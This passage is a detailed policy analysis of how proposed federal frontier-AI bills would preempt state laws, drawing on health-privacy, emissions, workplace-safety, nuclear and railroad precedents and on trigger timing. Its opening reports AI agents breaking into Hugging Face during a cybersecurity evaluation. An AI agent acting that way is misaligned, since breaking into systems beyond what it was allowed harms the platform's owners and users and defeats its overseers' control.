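In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. All four texts claim to spare generally applicable law, and a case like this tests whether they do.

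The June draft's exception for deployment would help California little if OpenAI was still testing the agents, because the draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model before release. California would need the draft's separate protection for general laws and common-law remedies. That protection would cover a claim that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care or created a public nuisance, because the same duties apply to a chemical plant. Trahan told Hendrix in June that the cases then pending against Meta and OpenAI would proceed under the draft. A claim for breaking SB 53 would be different, because that act applies only to frontier developers and the draft would displace at least its rules on testing before release.

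OpenAI could still argue that a general law becomes a rule about development when a court uses it to decide how a company should test its models. *Morales* shows that this argument can succeed, since the attorneys general there were also enforcing general statutes. But the June draft has an exception for general laws, which the airline act lacked. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, Just Security reports, developers have instead argued that general law does not cover them at all, because a chatbot is a service not subject to product liability and they owe users no duty of care. A clause that protects general laws cannot help plaintiffs if courts accept those arguments.

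The July bill should not preempt most of the case, because a claim about weak safeguards is not about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. It could limit the remedy, though. In a settlement or judgment, a state may want the company to hire an outside monitor and send regular safety reports to the attorney general. Section 9(b) lists an "order" among the things a state may not adopt or enforce. An order requiring OpenAI to undergo audits and report on catastrophic risk falls within the listed subjects and might count as targeting an AI developer. California could then win damages or civil penalties but not the supervision that might prevent another attack.

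The outcome under the White House framework would be less predictable. Its shield for developers covers misuse by third parties, so it should not apply here, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The company could still argue that the suit unduly burdens AI development. The moratorium's exception protected general rules that applied in the same way to comparable technology, so the parties would likely have disputed what software is comparable to an autonomous agent.

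The protections in both House bills also have a weakness that *Geier* exposed. The June draft's exceptions begin "Nothing in this section preempts", and the July bill's are also limited to "this section". They restrict the express preemption clause but do not stop a court from finding that a lawsuit conflicts with another part of the act. OpenAI could argue that a verdict against it contradicts a framework that met the federal minimum requirements, or contradicts safeguards that a licensed auditor had approved. A drafter who wants suits like California's to continue should write "nothing in this Act", state that compliance with the act is not a defense to liability under general law, and allow courts to order audits and reports as a remedy for proven violations.

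## Whether stronger state rules survive, and who decides what counts as stronger

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding to the federal rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Representative Trahan released an updated summary that instead calls for "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the bill would stand and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan did not release the bill's text that day but promised it later, Targeted News Service reported.

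Two more bills followed within two weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and published draft text on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

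The elections explain part of the shift, but pressure for a floor had been building since the summer's AI hacking incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal floor that would let states go further. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had endorsed the July bill, which included a ceiling.

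Most Republicans have not made this shift. Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, had presented it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation, according to his office. He is still talking with Trahan but is not sponsoring the revised version. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills, all of which will need to start again when the new Congress convenes in January.

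### What the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would require

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a model must pass.

Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI, the federal center that evaluates models, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most duties would start 18 months after enactment.

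Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In the same release, Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. The White House helped defeat Doug Fiefia's safety bill in Utah in February.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a federal license before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, not government staff, would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act would use the same kind of auditor but set no binding federal safety standards.

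A federal floor is harder to draft when the statute also licenses models. If Commerce approved a model and a state then banned it as too dangerous, the developer would argue conflict preemption, and courts have ruled both ways on that argument for approved drugs. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, and a federal judge blocked the ban because it undermined the agency's decision. But in 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia keep its restrictions on an approved abortion drug. Calling the statute a floor would leave the question to the courts, so a drafter who wants states to be able to ban a licensed model should say that federal approval does not limit a state's power to restrict it.

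### When two rules need comparing at all

Suppose a federal law requires an annual audit and a report of any serious incident within 72 hours, while one state requires a report within 24 hours but no audit. Neither law is clearly more protective, because there is no common unit for comparing an audit with a faster report. An audit can find a weakness before anything goes wrong, while a fast report helps officials contain damage that has already started.

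If the state rule adds to the federal one, the company still has to do the federal audit, so it doesn't matter that the state doesn't require one. The only comparison is between the state's 24-hour reporting deadline and the federal 72-hour one. If a company could follow the state law *instead of* the federal one, the audit would be lost, and somebody would have to weigh that loss against the faster report.

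The simplest federal floor leaves every state law in place unless a company cannot obey both it and the federal law, so no one has to rank the laws by strength. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed something close to this at the December panel. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption.

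Trahan's version, as summarized, requires ranking state laws against the federal one, because weaker state laws would be preempted even if a company could easily obey both. Fiefia's Utah bill gives companies 15 days to report incidents, which is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, so that deadline would be preempted. Its public safety plan might be too, unless Utah could show that it required more than the federal framework. The plan for protecting children from chatbots would survive only because the July bill separately protects laws on minors. Under the simpler kind of floor, Utah could keep the whole bill.

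A federal floor that preempts weaker state laws would give industry some of what it wants by removing state laws that duplicate the federal rules and leaving only those that go further. It would also invite a lawsuit over each remaining law, since a company that disliked the law would have a reason to call it weaker.

Even a simple provision can be stricter for some companies and looser for others. The state acts define a large developer as one with $500 million in annual revenue, while the July federal bill requires $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending is large only under state law, while one with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending is large only under the federal bill. If the revised bill keeps those thresholds, neither definition is stricter overall.

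Congress has faced this problem before, and has given the decision to judges in one case and to federal agencies in others.

### Health privacy: courts compare one provision at a time

The federal health privacy rules, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), limit when hospitals, doctors and insurers may disclose medical records. The act lets a state privacy law stand if it is "more stringent" than the federal rule.

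Under the test, a hospital first asks whether the state provision is "contrary" to the federal one, meaning that the hospital cannot comply with both or that the state provision obstructs the federal purpose. If not, the hospital obeys both. If so, it asks which is more stringent, using criteria listed in the regulations. A state law is more stringent if it forbids a disclosure that the federal rule allows, gives patients more access to their own records, gives them more information, or requires more detailed or longer-lasting record-keeping. For anything else, the more stringent law is the one that gives the individual greater privacy protection.

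No official approves state laws in advance under this test. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed in 1999 to issue advisory opinions on which laws qualified, but dropped the idea from the final rule. Hospitals and their lawyers make the first judgment, and courts settle disputes. A state provision stops prevailing if a court finds it weaker than the federal rule, or if the federal rule later becomes stronger.

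Doctors in South Carolina argued that the test was too vague to be constitutional. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2003, but courts have still had to decide slowly, case by case, which state rules survive. Georgia, for example, let defense lawyers talk informally to the former doctors of a patient who had sued. In 2008, five years after the federal rule began to apply to most providers, the Georgia Supreme Court held that the federal rule displaced the state practice because it gave patients more control over those conversations.

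The list works fairly well because it protects one party, the patient, and usually in one way, by limiting disclosure. A similar list for frontier AI could include shorter deadlines, more kinds of reportable incidents, coverage of more companies, and auditors with fewer ties to the developer. But some requirements would be hard to rank. Requiring companies to publish more about their safeguards would inform the public but might also inform attackers. A 24-hour deadline for every incident might bring faster warnings or many incomplete reports. For requirements like these, Congress should say which direction counts as protective, or leave them out of the ranking and let the state rule stand.

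### California's cars: an agency approves the whole package

By contrast, Section 209 of the Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the bar for California unless it finds one of the reasons for refusal listed in the Act. Only California qualifies, since it was the only state with its own standards before March 30, 1966.

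California first determines that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. It then applies to the EPA, which gives notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The agency can refuse only if that determination was arbitrary and capricious, if the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements on feasibility and lead time. A car that meets the California standards counts as meeting the federal ones.

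Congress added the words "in the aggregate" to the Clean Air Act in 1977 because California wanted tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and was willing to accept looser limits on carbon monoxide to get them. The earlier text required the state's standards to be more stringent than the federal ones, which made that trade hard to justify. The amendment let California judge its standards as a package and limited the EPA to reviewing whether that judgment was reasonable.

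Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, the state explains why its package of rules protects people at least as well as the federal one, and the reviewer does not redo the calculation. That is a workable way to compare a fast incident report with an audit. The weakness is that the reviewer's decision can change with the administration. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse-gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009, under a new president. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Section 209 contains no procedure for withdrawing a waiver, so in 2019 the agency relied on what it called its inherent power to reconsider.

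In 2025, the EPA under President Trump sent Congress three California waivers as if they were ordinary regulations, which Congress can cancel by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. The waivers covered a rule phasing out sales of new gasoline cars and two rules on trucks. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that such waivers are not rules under that act. The Senate voted to cancel them anyway, and Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the act did not apply. The government's defense relies partly on a provision that bars courts from reviewing actions under the act. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form, so the dispute could affect future waivers too.

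The approval process is also slow. California asked for the gasoline-car waiver in May 2023 and received it in December 2024, and could not lawfully enforce the standards in the meantime.

If Congress gave Commerce the same role, state AI laws would need approval from a department that Trump has already ordered to list the "onerous" ones. A Democratic administration might be just as quick to approve every state law as a Trump administration would be to reject them. Drafters could keep the aggregate test and the deference to the state but drop the waiver. A state would publish its finding that its law is at least as protective as federal rules, and the law would take effect. A company that disagreed would have to persuade a court that the finding was unreasonable.

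### Workplace safety: a state plan replaces the federal one

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state take over regulating workplace safety if the Labor Department approves its plan. The state's standards and their enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones. The state must also have enough qualified staff and money, and a right to enter workplaces. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run plans that cover private employers.

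After the department approves a state's plan, it can keep enforcing federal standards alongside the state. By law, it must wait at least three years before it can conclude from the state's record that the plan works, and it gives up its own enforcement only after reaching that conclusion. It pays up to half of the state's costs and reviews the program regularly. When the department issues a new standard, the state normally has six months to match it. If a state substantially fails to keep its commitments, the department can withdraw approval after notice and a hearing, and the state can appeal to a federal court.

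The threat of withdrawal can work even if the department never carries it out. In April 2022 the department proposed to revoke Arizona's final approval, partly because the state had not adopted an emergency COVID-19 standard for health care. Arizona changed its law so that it could adopt such standards faster, and the department dropped the proposal in February 2023.

Measuring how well rules work is harder than comparing their texts. The Labor Department's inspector general concluded in 2011 that the department had not determined whether state programs were at least as effective as its own at improving workplace safety. The department had mostly checked activities, such as inspections, rather than injuries. Outcomes would be far harder to use for catastrophic AI risk, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one is weak evidence that the rules work.

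States without an approved plan have little room to set stricter rules. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not add its own stricter training and licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers, because a federal standard already covered the subject and Illinois had no approved plan.

The act also allows a state standard for products sold in interstate commerce only if "compelling local conditions" require it. California's car waiver has a similar condition, which the state meets by pointing to its smog. But a frontier model is the same product in every state, and the risk that it helps somebody make a weapon is no greater in one state than in another. A local-conditions test in a federal AI law would therefore probably defeat every state frontier act, however protective.

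### Radioactive materials: the regulator sorts the rules in advance

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1959, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give states authority to regulate certain radioactive materials, such as those used in hospitals and industrial gauges. About forty "Agreement States" have taken on this authority, while the NRC still regulates reactors.

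A governor certifies that the state has an adequate program and wants the responsibility. The NRC publishes the proposed agreement for comment, decides whether the program protects public health and is compatible with its own, and then gives up its authority over the materials the agreement covers. Teams of NRC and state staff review each program about every four years. A poor review can lead to closer oversight or probation, and the NRC can suspend or end the agreement after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In an emergency, it can suspend part of an agreement without notice or a hearing.

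The NRC's way of defining "compatible" is useful for AI. The agency assigns each federal rule to a category. States must adopt some rules in essentially identical form, among them the basic radiation dose limits and the warning symbol, because differences would cause confusion. They must do the same for rules with effects across state borders, such as the paperwork that travels with radioactive waste. For other rules, a state need only meet the essential objective and may be stricter. A last group is optional. Because the NRC has already settled where a state may be stricter, nobody has to decide whether a state's program as a whole is stronger than the federal one.

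Congress could sort the frontier rules the same way. Definitions, the computing threshold and the form of an incident report would have to be the same nationwide, but states could still require more frequent or broader audits, or impose heavier penalties. Uniform definitions would also address a complaint by Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, who said at the December panel that states define AI products differently. Congress should do the sorting itself, because putting a rule in the uniform category preempts stronger state versions, and Commerce could otherwise turn the federal floor into a ceiling one category at a time.

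The table applies the four tests to the earlier example, in which a state requires a report within 24 hours but no audit, and federal law requires a report within 72 hours and an annual audit.

| Model | Who decides | Fate of the state law |
|---|---|---|
| Health privacy | Companies first, then courts | The deadline stands; the missing audit is irrelevant |
| California's cars | State, with limited agency review | Stands if the state can reasonably argue that speed makes up for the audit |
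| Workplace safety | Federal agency | Probably fails until the state adds an equally effective check |
| Agreement States | Federal agency, in advance | Depends on whether incident deadlines are in the uniform category |

The health privacy approach, which keeps state law in force until a court rules otherwise, fits frontier AI best. The waiver and the state plan were designed for states that take over the whole job. In frontier AI, states would be adding to a federal system, and none has proposed taking over CAISI's evaluations.

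### State attorneys general as enforcers of federal rules

Under the July FRONTIER Act, states could also enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the developers' reports, including the redacted audits, and could sue for the same daily penalties as the federal attorney general, according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office. Because the role is optional, the bill does not violate the rule against commandeering state officials.

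Letting state attorneys general enforce the bill would give a state more leverage over a company than the state's own law does. If a large developer went 30 days without publishing a required framework, a state attorney general could seek up to $30 million under the bill, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. Federal enforcement also depends on the current administration's priorities, while it is unlikely that all fifty state attorneys general would stop enforcing the law at the same time.

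Interest among state attorneys general may be growing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Republican attorneys general have also sued technology companies aggressively, however.

But a state attorney general could enforce only what the federal law requires. If Commerce set lenient minimum requirements for frameworks, California could sue a company for missing them but could not require stricter ones. Only the Commerce Secretary could use the July bill's emergency power, the one part of the bill that could stop a dangerous model. State enforcement makes up for federal inaction but does little about weak federal rules, so it is a poor substitute for letting stronger state laws stand. It was still a real concession when the bill set a ceiling on state rules.

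Several attorneys general might also sue over the same lapse. Congress dealt with this in 2009, when it let state attorneys general enforce the federal health privacy rules. A state must, where feasible, notify the federal department before suing, the department may join the case, and no state may sue while a federal action over the same violation is pending. The state's damages for repeated violations of one requirement are capped at $25,000 a year, which is too little to influence a frontier developer. An AI law could copy the coordination rules and leave out the cap. If it sets a floor that states can exceed, it would also need to specify whether a state can collect under both its own act and the federal one for a single missed report.

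### Whether a floor keeps the patchwork

Industry objects that under a federal floor, a company would have to meet the federal rule and still check every state for stricter rules, leaving it with many state rulebooks and a federal one as well. Ahead of the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave industry with the patchwork it has now. Schruers wants a harmonized national approach, which a floor would not guarantee.

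Butler argues that a strong enough federal law would become the common standard because states would have little reason to add to it. Experience with workplace safety partly supports this. Most states with approved plans adopt standards identical to the federal ones, though they are allowed to go further. They tend to diverge where federal rules leave a gap, as California did in 2005 with rules to protect outdoor workers from heat. The states regulating frontier AI have also converged on their own so far.

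The federal standard would have to be strong, though, for states to be content with it. The evidence from workplace safety comes from states that had to win federal approval, a requirement that discourages experiments. States needed no such approval for health privacy laws, and hospital systems that work across state lines have to track different state rules on records about mental health, HIV and other sensitive subjects. The states probably won't all be content with the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would leave them less to add.

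The patchwork of incident-reporting rules could shrink without preemption, because the state acts already let officials accept a federal standard in place of their own. The July bill's reporting rules look at least as strict as California's and New York's, so officials in both states would have good grounds to accept them, and one federal report could then satisfy both states. Illinois could accept the federal standard in place of its whole act if the federal audits were equivalent. But state officials could decline, or change their minds later. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a federal audit satisfy any state audit requirement except for items the state adds.

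Carmakers got a tighter limit on state rules. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's emission standards, but only if the standards are identical and the state gives manufacturers two years' notice. States may not force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that meets neither the federal nor the California standard. More than a dozen states have used the option, but carmakers have never had to plan for more than two sets of emission standards.

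An AI version would let each state either rely on the federal rules or copy one approved stricter set word for word, so companies would face at most two sets of rules. But Congress would have to choose which state writes the stricter set. Illinois has as good a claim as California, because its act requires an audit, the main thing the other two acts lack. Other states could still lobby the chosen state, but their voters could not remove its legislators.

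## When state authority ends: choosing the trigger

The trigger in a preemption law is the event on which state law stops applying, such as enactment, a final federal rule or an official finding. If state law stops applying before the federal duties begin, there is a regulatory gap in which companies are under neither. The preemption section of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, six months to a year before several of the federal duties. Congress has used at least five triggers in older laws on food, railroads, chemicals and banks.

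### Enactment

Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food had been in force for four weeks when the federal disclosure law voided it on July 29, 2016. The Department of Agriculture had two years to write the federal standard and took almost five months longer, publishing it on December 21, 2018. It then phased the standard in, and companies did not have to comply until January 1, 2022.

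The gap lasted about five years and five months. Congress had allowed two years for writing the rule, and the department finished less than half a year late. The phase-in added three years, so a drafter who guards only against late rules would miss the largest part of the gap.

This gap probably did little harm. Shoppers lost information but not protection from a known hazard, and some labels stayed on packages after the duty to print them ended, because General Mills and other big manufacturers had already started labeling nationwide. Legislators passed the frontier AI laws because they think there is a hazard, so a gap of that length would be much harder to defend. The 2025 House moratorium used the same trigger but included no federal rules to replace the state laws, so its gap would have lasted the full ten years.

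States can write triggers too. As Fu and Phillips-Robins note, Connecticut and Maine passed food-labeling laws in 2013 and 2014 that would take effect only once enough other states had passed similar ones. A state that wanted a strict AI rule without becoming an outlier could do the same.

### A federal rule on the same subject

Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, a state may adopt or keep a railroad safety law until the Secretary of Transportation "prescribes a regulation or issues an order covering the subject matter". After that, the state may still have a stricter rule for an essentially local hazard if the rule is compatible with federal law and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

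Most disputes are about what "covering" means. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a train had killed a truck driver at a crossing in Georgia, and his widow sued under state law, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices. The Supreme Court held that a federal regulation must "substantially subsume" a subject to displace state law, not merely touch on it. Federal speed limits met that test, so she lost the speed claim. Her other claim survived because the federal rules on warning devices did not cover that crossing.

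An agency may also try to end state authority without writing a rule. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew size for trains. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal and announced that the withdrawal itself preempted state laws requiring two-person crews. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the agency had not notified the public that it planned to preempt state laws. The agency issued a two-person rule in 2024. State crew laws could stand for most of those eight years, which is the purpose of the "until" wording. But a Commerce Department hostile to state AI laws could try the same move by declaring, after a brief study, that no rule on model audits was necessary and that states could not require such audits.

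Another weakness of the railroad wording is that it ends state authority when the Secretary prescribes a regulation, which may be years before companies have to comply. The food-labeling standard took three years to move from publication to mandatory compliance, so a trigger tied to publication would have left a gap of that length.

Federal requirements for medical devices can displace state requirements one product at a time. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar state requirements that differ from or add to a federal requirement "applicable" to the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads this to mean that the federal requirement must be specific to the particular device. Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the part at issue because it was substantially equivalent to older products. That kind of review took about 20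 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit proceed because the FDA had never set safety requirements for that device.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during heart surgery. The FDA had given the device full approval, which fixed its design and labeling, and the Court held 8 to 1 that federal law preempted the patient's suit. The two cases involved the same statute and the same manufacturer but had opposite results because federal officials had closely examined only one of the products.

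Federal review was slow to replace state law under this approach. In 2009, more than thirty years after the 1976 law, the Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA was still clearing some types of high-risk device through the quicker route. State lawsuits remained available for those devices in the meantime, so patients had no gap in protection, but manufacturers did not have uniform rules.

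An AI law could use the same logic by ending a state's audit requirement only for developers that a licensed federal auditor has assessed. Other developers would remain under state law.

### A finding that federal rules are adequate

Some of the rules that Congress wanted to make uniform in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 were already in federal food law. Six older provisions covered matters such as misleading containers and artificial flavors, but it was unclear whether the FDA was implementing them well enough to justify removing the state versions, so Congress asked for a check before doing so.

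The act, signed on November 8, 1990, required the government to hire an outside body to study state labeling laws and judge whether the FDA was adequately implementing the six provisions. The Institute of Medicine, a private adviser to the government, did the study. The FDA had to publish a proposed list of adequate and inadequate provisions within nine months of enactment and a final list within 24 months. The act would preempt state rules under each provision listed as adequate. For the others, the FDA had to revise its regulations within 30 months, and state rules would remain in force until the revisions took effect.

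The study was due in six months, but the institute did not publish its report until 1992. The FDA found most of the provisions adequate but treated the one on misleading containers as inadequate, and in 1993 it issued a rule on slack fill, the empty space in a package. State law on each subject stayed in force until officials had judged the federal replacement, so there was no gap.

The act used a different trigger for the new nutrition panel. It preempted state rules when the federal regulations took effect, which for most packaged foods was May 1994. Congress also provided that if the FDA missed its two-year deadline for the nutrition rules, its proposed rules would count as final. The FDA published the final rules on January 6, 1993, about two months late, but this default kept the delay from mattering much.

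The same kind of default applied to the list of adequate provisions, where it is riskier. If the FDA never issued a final list, the proposed list would become final, and states would lose authority over everything on it. An agency that wanted to end state rules could propose a broad list and never issue a final one.

An AI version could build on a study already in the July bill. The House text requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year, starting a year after enactment, on whether enough licensed auditors exist and how independent they are from the industry. Congress could let state audit rules stand until the Commerce Secretary, after receiving that report, found that the federal system was working. The Secretary, not the GAO, would have to make the finding because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give the head of the GAO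 the power to execute the law.

### A pause while the agency studies

The 2016 law that rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act stops states from acting while the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether a chemical is dangerous. The pause begins when the EPA defines the scope of its risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical. It ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline is three years after the EPA starts the evaluation, with a possible six-month extension. Once the pause ends, states may restrict the chemical again until a federal rule takes effect or the EPA finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk.

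The pause blocks only new restrictions. Congress protected state actions taken before April 22, 2016, two months before President Obama signed the law, so that legislatures could not rush to pass new bans before it took effect. Congress also protected later actions under older state laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals. A state can apply for an exemption from the pause, and if the EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state rule can go ahead.

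In December 2019 the EPA chose 20 high-priority chemicals, and it finished defining the scope of its evaluations around September 2020. It had not finished any of the evaluations by the extended deadline in June 2023, so states regained their power after less than three years. The EPA completed its evaluation of formaldehyde around the start of 2025, about 18 months late.

Under an exception in the chemicals law, states may still impose reporting and other information requirements that federal law does not already impose. The California and New York frontier acts consist almost entirely of such requirements, so a pause copied word for word from that law would barely affect them. A state could still require a safety plan, though it could not ban a dangerous model.

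### A window for states to opt out

The Riegle-Neal Act of September 29, 1994, let banks merge across state lines starting on June 1, 1997. Before that date, any state could opt out by passing a law that applied equally to all out-of-state banks. The 32-month window included regular sessions in both 1995 and 1997 for states such as Texas and Montana, whose legislatures meet every other year. Only those two states opted out, and Texas reversed its decision in 1999 and Montana in 2001.

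A state that opted out kept outside banks from merging in, but it kept its own banks from merging with banks in other states too. Banks could also get around the opt-out. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a bank in El Paso move its main office just over the border into New Mexico and keep its Texas branches.

No regulatory gap arose, because federal and state supervisors already oversaw banks and the act removed a barrier to entry without removing safety rules. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, which has no federal regulator. A state would also lose almost nothing by opting out. California's developers would keep their access to other states' markets if California kept SB 53. California, New York and Illinois would have the most reason to opt out, and because developers sell the same model everywhere, their three laws would still set a national standard. An opt-out window for AI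 would therefore probably leave the most important state laws in force.

### A timetable for an AI law

Suppose the president signs a preemptive frontier law on March 1, 2027, and Congress gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, as the FRONTIER Act does. The rules would be due on August 28, 2027. The table shows how many days a developer would spend with neither state nor federal duties in three cases. In the first, Commerce finishes the rules on time and companies must comply immediately. In the second, Commerce finishes a year late and companies must again comply immediately. In the third, Commerce publishes the rules on time, but the duties begin 18 months after enactment, on September 1, 2028, as most duties would under the SAFE AI Act.

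| State duties end at | Rules on time | Rules a year late | Duties start after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 180 days | 546 days | 550 days |
| Publication of the final rule | 0 | 0 | 370 days |
| Date companies must obey the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding of adequacy, 24 months after enactment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date companies must obey the rule, with a pause on new state laws | 0 for existing laws; no new ones for 180 days | Same | Same |
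| Close of a one-year opt-out window | 0 | 180 days | 184 days |

The last row applies only to states that stay in, since states that opt out have no gap. A 32-month window like the one for banks would leave no gap in any of the three cases.

Enactment is the only trigger that leaves a gap in regulation even when everything goes to plan. A year's delay and an 18-month start date also result in almost the same number of days without regulation, although legislators would probably see the delay as a failure and the start date as a courtesy to industry.

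The SAFE AI Act would not itself produce the 550-day gap, because it leaves stronger state laws in force. Its emergency powers would also begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues still call timing the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The third column would matter if a compromise combined the SAFE AI Act's start date with the July bill's preemption clause.

The event that starts the 18 months also matters. In the table they run from enactment, so if Commerce finished a year late, on August 28, 2028, companies would have only four days to prepare. Industry would object, and Congress might respond by counting from the final rule instead. Duties would then begin on February 28, 2030. A fact sheet on the June draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) confirms that its ban on state laws would expire three years after enactment, which on this timetable is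 March 1, 2030. Federal duties would therefore apply for only one day of the three-year ban.

Triggers that avoid a gap often create an overlap. Under a 24-month finding, companies would have both state and federal duties for 551 days if the rules were on time and for 185 days if they were a year late. For the current frontier laws, the overlap adds little burden because a developer can satisfy all three states with much the same documents. The burden would be greater if Commerce designed its forms and definitions without looking at the states'.

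A pause protects existing laws and limits new ones. For example, it would stop Utah from passing Doug Fiefia's safety bill in the spring of 2027. If Commerce missed the August deadline, the pause would end anyway and Utah could pass the bill. Drafters would need to define an "existing" law by its adoption date so that the Illinois audit duty counts.

During a gap, negligence and fraud law would still offer some protection, as would informal federal pressure. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, for instance, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. But neither existing law nor federal pressure would give a state attorney general a safety plan to review or a safety duty to enforce against developers.

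### The July bill, duty by duty

The FRONTIER Act's timetable is more complicated than the example because its duties start at different times. The next table assumes that the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027, and that its preemption clause covers existing state laws, a disputed reading.

| Duty | Where state law already requires it | Federal start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | All three states | Enactment | None |
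| Incident reports to government | All three states | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due Aug. 28, 2027 | 180 days |
| Published safety framework | California and New York; Illinois from Jan. 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 | 366 days; 60 days in Illinois |
| Registration | New York and Illinois | March 1, 2028 | 366 days |
| Compliance audit | Illinois, from Jan. 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 | 60 days |
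| Assessment by a licensed auditor | None | One year after Commerce licenses an auditor able to take the work | No state duty to lose |

Of the gaps that would really affect safety, the framework's is the longest. Large developers would probably leave their existing documents online, since taking them down would look bad. But for a year, no AI safety law would require a company to follow its framework, and it could weaken the framework without facing a fine.

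However, companies would have to publish frameworks in March 2028 even if Commerce issued its minimum requirements late, because Section 4 lists what a framework must cover and sets its own date. This works like the default in the nutrition act, though a framework written without minimum requirements could be as vague as the ones companies file now.

The incident-report gap could grow, because the federal duty is to report through a channel that Commerce has yet to build. If the channel opened a year late, the 180 days would become 546. From the first day, developers would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The power to issue emergency orders would also begin at enactment, but an official who receives no incident reports would have trouble knowing when to use it.

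The licensed assessments have no fixed start date. If Commerce licensed an auditor on the day its rules were due, the first developers would have to hire one by August 28, 2028. If no qualified auditor applied, the requirement would never take effect, and states still could not create their own. No state has such a requirement today, so this would block only laws that states might otherwise have passed.

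At least one other state, Connecticut, has a frontier law, according to Tam's *United States*, a review for the law firm Baker McKenzie. That law is limited to requiring internal channels for reporting risks and protecting whistleblowers. The July clause covers disclosures to outsiders and reports to government, so Connecticut's rules would probably survive it.

Trahan's November revision should shorten these gaps, because more protective state laws would remain in force. It may not close them, since weaker state laws would still be preempted. California gives companies 15 days to report incidents, while the July bill gives them 72 hours. If the revision keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect at enactment, it would preempt California's deadline before the federal reporting channel exists. New York and Illinois already require reports within 72 hours, but their deadlines could be preempted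 too, because a state law that only matches the federal one might not count as more protective. The bill could avoid these problems by comparing state laws only with federal duties that companies must already obey.

### Who gains from delay

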